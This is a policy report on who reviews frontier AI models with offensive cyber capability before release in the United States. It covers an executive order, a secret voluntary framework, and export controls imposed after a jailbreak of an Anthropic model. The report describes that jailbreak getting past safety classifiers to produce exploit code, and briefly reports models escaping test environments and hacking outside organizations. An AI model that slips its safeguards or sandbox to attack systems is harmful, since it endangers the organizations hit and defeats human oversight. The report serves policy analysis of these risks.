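# Who should set release review standards for AI models with offensive cyber capability, and where CISA and standards bodies fit in

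## Who reviews AI models before release in the United States

In a release review, someone other than the developer examines an AI model before anyone else gets access to it, and the review can affect whether or how the developer releases it. The reviewer may have a veto or only give advice. The term excludes a company's tests of its own model and outside research on a model already on sale. American officials began to pursue the idea seriously in 2026, when frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) became good enough at attacking computer systems that several agencies wanted early access to them.

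Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Nearly all software contains flaws, called vulnerabilities. An attacker has to find one, write code (an exploit) that uses it to make the software misbehave, and then move from the first machine to others until they reach the data or controls they want. A model may do well at one of these steps and badly at the next. The same ability helps defenders, since a software company that finds a flaw in its own product can issue a patch before anyone attacks. Whether a capable model helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends largely on who gets it first and how long they have it before everyone else does.

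Developers usually release models in stages. A developer may first give access to trusted partners, usually so these organizations can repair their own systems, and then sell access to the public while keeping the model on its own servers. A model kept this way is called "closed", and its developer can withdraw it. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes the parameters for anyone to download, after which no one can withdraw the model.

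The question of who reviews AI models before release became urgent in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic warned that its Claude Mythos Preview model was adept at finding vulnerabilities and kept it from the public. The company gave the model to selected partners so that they could harden their defenses first, as CBS News recounted in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic made these decisions itself, and another company with a similar model could have chosen differently. The Trump administration's work on AI security sped up after the warning, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and it became more urgent in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and hacked outside organizations.

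### Five tasks

Any release review requires five tasks, but proposals that name an agency for the job often cover only one or two of them.

1. Writing the criteria: what a model must be able to do before it counts as dangerous, how to measure that, and which precautions would be enough.
2. Testing the model against the criteria. This takes people who can attack computer systems themselves, secure machines to run the model on, and the developer's cooperation.
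3. Deciding what follows from the result. Release may go ahead, wait, or go ahead for some users only.
4. Enforcing the decision if the developer disagrees with it.
5. Getting the flaws repaired. A strong model finds real vulnerabilities in software that hospitals, banks and governments run, and someone has to tell the makers, set an order of priority and see that patches reach the users.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles most of these tasks for cars. It crashes cars into walls, analyzes the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national standards, a comparison the Associated Press drew in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The agency can also order recalls, which covers enforcement and repair, but car makers certify their own vehicles before sale without needing its approval. For AI models, these tasks are split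 among several bodies with quite different legal powers.

### The bodies and their legal powers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement institute in the Commerce Department. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) notes that NIST dates from 1901, keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and plays a large part in American data encryption standards. NIST is not a regulator. Companies follow its standards because customers or other agencies ask them to, or because contracts require it.

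The government's AI testing center, CAISI, is part of NIST. Its official name since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave it a mandate to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. No rule requires developers to show CAISI a model before release.

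The Commerce Department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. BIS can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or shares them with foreign nationals, and violators face penalties. Congress designed this power for exports, not as a general safety check on software sold within the United States.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber defense agency in the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue binding operational directives that require federal civilian agencies to act, for instance to patch a flaw by a given date. It has no comparable power over private companies and works with them mainly through warnings, advice and shared information.

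The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, the networks that carry classified, military and intelligence work. Its staff have firsthand experience with offensive cyber operations, but the agency has no regulatory authority over AI developers.

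The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, heads a small White House office that Congress created in 2021 to advise the president and coordinate cyber policy among agencies. He can convene the agencies but cannot issue rules to industry.

The Treasury is the lead department for the security of the financial sector, whose firms are among the most likely targets of an attack. It can also impose sanctions on foreign persons, but it has no general authority over software makers.

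No statute instructs any of the seven to review AI models before release; there is an executive order instead. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained in August that the country "still lacks a statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

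### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. This one does not try to bind them, and it opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 2 covers defense, with CISA responsible for civilian federal networks, and section 3 covers the review of models.

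The treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the director of CISA) have the main responsibility for building the review. Their 60-day deadline passed on August 1. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST). CISA must therefore help build the review, while NIST has a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI or BIS.

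Under section 3(a) the three officials must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The officials must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model capable enough to deserve early attention. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of NSA, who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Department of War. Those consulted have no vote. The list omits the director of NIST, although NIST is the government's measurement institute and houses its AI testing center.

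"Such a determination" directly follows a phrase about the threshold, so the natural reading is that the NSA director sets the threshold. The text names no official who decides whether a particular model meets it. Under section 3(b)(i), developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out, but the section doesn't specify an agency. Whoever maintains the benchmark and the threshold will probably also apply them.

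The threshold in Section 3(a) measures only capability. Two models equally skilled at intrusion fall on the same side of it even if one has strong safeguards (refusal training, misuse filters, customer identity checks) and the other has none. Officials can use such a threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to determine which are safe to release, and no other clause provides a test for that.

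Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework that the officials had to design with developers. A participating company would approach the government while its model is still under development to learn whether the model is covered. If it is, the company would give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The government and the company would work together to select the partners who get early access, taking the security of critical infrastructure into account. Conditions on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure would protect the model while officials have it.

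The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the partners get it. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* and Agence France-Presse does in The Standard's article. If the partners spend two months on repairs before the public release, officials will have had the model up to three months before the public. A May draft of the order had allowed the government up to 90 days.

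The 30-day period also limits how long officials have access to a model. The order does not require them to finish testing in that time or to report a conclusion, and they share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers do not have to hold a model back if the results are bad. The 30-day limit applies only to models already found to be covered, and the order sets no deadline for that finding.

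The order gives officials a say in which partners receive a powerful model early, a change from Anthropic's practice with Mythos. Partners with early access can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool, so the choice of partners determines who gets that protection. The order has no rule for resolving disagreements between the company and the government over who should be included. Because participation is voluntary, the company can presumably end a disagreement by withdrawing.

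Under section 3(c), which the administration's allies and critics both cite, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not ban such requirements under other laws, and section 5 preserves any authority those laws give an agency. Export control is one such authority, and the government used it in the same month to take two Anthropic models effectively off the market for a time, as Forlini recounts. Section 5 also contains the usual provision that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer whose model stayed with officials for 45 days could not sue to enforce the order's 30-day period.

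The order's enforcement power is in Section 4, which directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This section applies to attackers after an attack and places no requirements on developers.

### The August framework

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Observers had expected to read the final version because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

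The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group at the White House, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini. The administration told the firms that it would not publish the document, though it planned a public event to promote it, Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the scheme, which is a practical weakness in any voluntary arrangement.

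Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. The best-supported detail is that it covers only closed models. Axios (relayed by Agence France-Presse), Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026) and The Straits Times all reported this within about a day of the meeting. The Straits Times's sources said officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face government tests. The order itself defines a covered frontier model as any model above the threshold, whether open or closed. If the reports are right, the exemption was added at the framework stage, and it removes open models from review even though no one can undo their release.

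Citing Politico, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the three companies sent joint comments on the draft. They asked that developers remain free to run A/B tests during development, which compare variants of a model, and the White House agreed. The Office of Science and Technology Policy was working on testing standards, and the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. The administration had already declared the framework complete, and CISA had shared responsibility for designing it.

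The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports that models under review are kept in secure environments, and that the developer's own employees can make only limited use of them during the 30 days. This claim deserves more caution, because the article is a partisan outlet's retelling of the Axios report and the order does not provide for any such restriction. Limiting employees' use would also burden a company far more than lending out a copy of the model.

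Reviews began before the framework. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the July 9 debut of GPT-5.6, and that Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. By late August, NSA had a key role in the new testing program. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

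In a letter of August 3, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, asked which agencies would decide whether a model posed a national security risk, how they would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On September 10, after the deadline, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished. By then, a coalition from left and right was calling for its release, and developers of open models had mostly not seen it, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

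### The Super Intelligence Force and after

In late September Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", which is why several bodies described below have those words in their names. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's effort to lead the world in the technology, and to coordinate its dealings with companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (the announcement is printed in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, director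 of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The Force has 120 days to produce recommendations, with a possible extension, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Counted from the announcement, that period ends at the start of February 2027. The Force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards, and how AI companies report breaches and hacks. The announcement gives it duties to coordinate and recommend, but no power to test a model or hold one back, and Executive Order 14409 is unchanged. None of the six people named runs NSA, CISA or NIST. Clayton does oversee the intelligence community, which includes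 NSA, so NSA, which has the strongest position under the order, now has a link to the head of the Force that the civilian agencies lack.

Meanwhile, the news site The Information reported on October 12 a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeats that report and adds that CAISI has a role in the framework for testing models before deployment, but does not specify the role. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November 8 CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then, the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

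According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department announced an SI Task Force on November 5 to organize its investigations and cases and to serve as its contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force deals with unlawful use of AI, as does section 4 of the June order, and its founding memorandum gives it no role in reviewing models.

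The other step, which bears more directly on repair, was a joint statement that the National Cyber Director's office, NSA and CISA issued on December 2 about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secret. American AI companies had disclosed model findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies assessed the findings together, and the agencies concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not say which systems were affected, and they urged industry and government to upgrade faster. NIST did not sign the statement, although it works on encryption standards.

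The order had already provided in general terms for repairing software flaws. Section 2(d) puts the Treasury in charge of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate different parties' scans of the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. Companies join it voluntarily. In early December 2026, the five tasks stood as follows.

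| Task | Who holds it | What remains unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly develop the classified cyber benchmark; the NSA director sets the threshold | Any standard for safeguards, or for what makes a covered model fit to release; criteria for open-weight models, which the framework reportedly exempts |
| Testing the model | NSA has a key part and CAISI some part, for developers that volunteer | A named lead tester; the roles of NIST and CISA, still unsettled in August and unpublished since |
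| Deciding | The developer decides on release; government and developer together select trusted partners | A government decision on release; a named official to rule on whether a given model is covered; an appeal |
| Enforcing the decision | Nobody under the order; BIS has export-control powers outside it | A general legal power to delay or stop a release |
| Getting the flaws repaired | The Treasury-led clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA; CISA can direct federal civilian agencies to patch | A duty on private software makers and operators to repair what a model finds |

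## The June 2026 export controls and the legal power to stop a release

The U.S. government has taken a released AI model off the market only once, in June 2026. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order whose section 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials removed the model under export law, which the order does not change.

### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for an attack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners doing defensive security work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

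Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Accounts differ on how Jassy came to speak to Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the problem on a scheduled White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent. A source in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting, said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Nolan also reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

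The next day Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide on a response. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They wanted him to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that the company complained of a 90-minute deadline, while a senior White House official claimed to have spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

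*How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post article that ran in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the Defense Department, the CIA and NSA had pushed for export controls, other officials had urged caution, and the question went to Trump for authorization. Lutnick had mostly been left out of earlier debates about Mythos and became involved because his department issues export controls. The Commerce Department provided the legal power, but the White House and the security agencies pressed for its use. None of these accounts puts CISA or CAISI among those who decided.

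Officials had other grievances besides the jailbreak. Some weeks earlier, they had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations due to receive Mythos. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Senior officials began to consider export controls at that point, according to the Post. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the South Korean company's name. One official also accused Anthropic of ignoring the voluntary testing regime in the June order, although that regime did not yet exist.

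### How serious the jailbreak was

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic first responded, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find.

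By June 30, Anthropic had spent two weeks on Amazon's report and conceded that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

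These tests come from the company with the most to gain from the result. If they are accurate, the shutdown took a good tool away from defenders without denying attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

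Still, the officials reasonably worried that a trick that gets an easy request past the safeguards might also work for a harder one, and on June 12 they could not rule that out. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of attack skills. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow holes, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all releases. The two sides had no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak must be before the government steps in, and the June order's benchmark would not have helped because it covers only capability.

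### The terms of Anthropic's return

Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign employees and to the organizations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve each of its users.

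On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and access to Fable resumed the next day. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. DW reports that Commerce could bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

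Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The company promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It also promised to share its findings on jailbreaks and misuse, join the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, and set aside computing power for government research.

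Anthropic presents these as commitments it chose to make, and some continue work it was already doing. But Anthropic had just lost its best product for 18 days, and the government could take it away again by sending a letter, so the company wasn't negotiating freely. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), though no statute requires such approval.

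### GPT-5.6

OpenAI also faced a delay. On June 26, the day Anthropic got its first relief, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked for the limit, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the launch, but did not expect to start with about 20 partners and need the government's approval for each.

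The public launch followed on July 9. OpenAI had called the limited preview a short-term step that should not become the default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government choosing customers.

OpenAI complied with a request, so it had no order to challenge and no license to apply for. Officials made the request shortly after Commerce had shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. Under the June order, the government and the developer would choose early partners together, but Altman told employees that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer".

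### How the export order worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a single list of controlled items for all exporters.

BIS can bypass the list with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national anywhere.

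Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore expressly approved the is-informed letter. But the provision applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" (text at FindLaw), a process that must include public notice and comment. Unless Commerce had already put these models or their technology through that process, its first legal ground is weak.

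The second provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the risk, given the models' reported capabilities, but no precedent for using the provision to control access by every foreign person.

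Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers, including people who might have helped repair the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

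The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off American citizens. A developer that verified citizenship at sign-up could have kept selling to them, including to criminals. Export controls can therefore stop a release entirely only when the developer cannot separate its customers by nationality, which is an odd basis for a general safety power.

The letter formally imposed a license requirement, not a ban. Anthropic could apply for licenses through the BIS website, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it shared the models without one. The requirement would last until BIS replaced or withdrew it.

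### Whether using a hosted model is an export

One question is whether a customer who uses Fable 5 receives an export. The customer sends a request to the model, which runs on servers in a data center, and gets back an answer. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the servers.

BIS had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

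The deemed-export rule has a similar problem, since it requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The essay says Commerce will probably respond by citing distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with a model a release.

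Rozenshtein has a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's answer explaining how to build such a tool might therefore be controlled technology, and the user plainly receives the answer. On this theory, Commerce could justify a blanket ban as a precaution if Fable's filters could not reliably block such answers.

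Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter weakens his argument because it controls the two models rather than particular answers, and it does not identify the controlled items that the models would help someone build. Commerce has a stronger case when it comes to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably releases the technology. For ordinary customers, the challengers have the better reading of the existing rules.

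### Why no court ruled

The export statute also makes export-control decisions hard to challenge in court. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to ask courts to overturn agency action as arbitrary or unexplained. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute, but those cases are harder to win. Congress exempted these decisions because they often depend on intelligence and diplomacy, and because a long lawsuit could let the goods leave the country before a judge ruled.

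Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and asked the court to vacate the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion.

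The government has ended other export disputes this way. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal as moot, meaning nothing remained to decide, after the State Department dropped its policy of denying a company's license applications. Courts can make an exception when officials could easily repeat what they did, and Lutnick's claim of a right to reimpose controls would have helped Legion argue for one. But someone would have had to keep paying for the lawsuit after getting the model back.

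Legion also argued on free speech grounds that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which sanctions law forbids the president to block. The government can reply that Commerce used the export statute, which has no such clause. The export regulations do exempt published software, which the Harvard essay describes as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. Commerce could answer that Anthropic only sold access to the software and never published it. That answer would undercut Commerce's own order, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not released it to them either.

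The constitutional claim does not depend on either clause. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The court added that the government may still regulate what the code does if it has a strong enough interest, such as national security. Commerce could use the same argument to justify restricting working exploit code, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban that also stops foreign customers from using Fable for ordinary work, such as writing a marketing plan.

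### The Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act is meant for mobilizing industry, and part of it lets the government demand information from companies. Any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell Commerce about the training, who held the weights and how they were protected. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

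Unlike Lutnick's 2026 letter, the reporting duty in Biden's order applied to every company above a published threshold and covered models for domestic use as well as exports. Critics doubted that a power to survey industry could support permanent reporting on a commercial technology, and no court settled the point. The duty gave Commerce information but no power to delay or stop a release, and developers ran the tests themselves. Lutnick's letter stopped two models and relied on a report that the government received through a phone call.

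### What a lawful review would have included

Due process in American law requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes away something valuable, but in an emergency officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Lutnick's defenders could fairly call June 12 an emergency. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks believed, attackers could have used it throughout a month-long notice period.

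Emergency powers normally expire. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side consents to an extension. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and Commerce never had to justify them to an independent reviewer. Congress could set a similar limit on orders stopping AI releases, so that they end after a fixed period unless the agency proves its case.

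A statute could just as easily require a written explanation of the reasons, with any classified part available to company staff who hold security clearances. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A statute could also provide an appeal to a court or an independent panel. Under the letter, Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a license from the department that had imposed the requirement.

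Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models on the basis of third-party assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the government arguably did the first of these, since it acted on a cyber risk that an outside company had found. But it did not provide the protection. An official told the Post that the administration had no plans to act against other companies' products, although Anthropic maintained that several of them could do what Fable had done. A statute could require the agency to treat similar models alike and give it authority over domestic releases, so that it would not have to present a safety decision as an export decision.

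Published criteria are harder to achieve, because Congress can order an agency to state which capabilities and safeguard failures justify stopping a release, but it cannot supply the measurements. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google only began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks after the June dispute. Without such a scale, an agency could satisfy the statute by saying it will stop models that pose "unacceptable risk", and a developer would know little more than Anthropic did on the afternoon of June 12.

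## The case for the National Security Agency

When officials debated the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, a major question was whether attackers could already use other tools to do what the jailbreak allowed. Answering it requires knowledge of attackers as well as models. NSA's operators break into foreign networks, and its defensive staff study how foreign services break into American ones. Its supporters think this experience makes the agency the natural reviewer.

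Someone with that experience can build test targets that resemble a real company's network, with monitoring software running and staff who respond to alarms. Hacking competitions, which supply many public benchmark tasks, usually include neither. An experienced operator also knows which part of an intrusion slows skilled people down. If the slow part is avoiding detection rather than finding a flaw, a model that only finds flaws quickly is less dangerous than its score implies.

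NSA also has staff with security clearances and networks built to keep out foreign spies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review, the trade news site MeriTalk reported in November. NSA is already preparing to run commercial models at the highest classification levels. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both NSA and the military's Cyber Command, set up a task force for this, and NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

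The agency can then compare a model with the tools that it and its adversaries already use, and it was reportedly doing so by spring 2026. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) describes trials in which NSA used Mythos to search Microsoft software for flaws and compared the process with its other tools. By August, according to a New York Times report that DiMolfetta relays, NSA was also using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

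No civilian agency could easily make that comparison, but it is most useful for judging the threat from hostile governments. A model that adds nothing to what Russian intelligence can already do may still turn a mediocre criminal into a competent one. The FBI and CISA, which deal with ransomware victims, probably know more about such criminals than the NSA does.

NSA's knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgment either. The agency reportedly pushed for the June export controls on Anthropic. If the company's later tests are right, the shutdown took little capability away from attackers. NSA may have had other reasons, since officials were also worried about who had received Mythos.

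Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a different argument two days after Trump signed the June order. He called models such as Mythos "cyber weapons" and suggested that the government could spend 30 days using one to look for weaknesses in systems such as power grids and public hospitals, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). He thought OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" had agreed that this was a good idea. A head start on repairing those weaknesses is a good reason to give the government early access, but NSA would not have to judge the model for the repairs to happen.

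### What NSA means by access

On August 27, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would "take advantage of that". DiMolfetta points out that access could mean using a service the developer runs, installing a version inside a government network, or receiving a model for security tests. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given NSA an unreleased model. He also promised that people would check the agency's use of AI for compliance with surveillance law, but that promise does not cover how NSA would review models.

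A June national security directive required intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. NSA is therefore a customer of the companies it would review, and its need to get new models quickly gives it a reason to approve them quickly.

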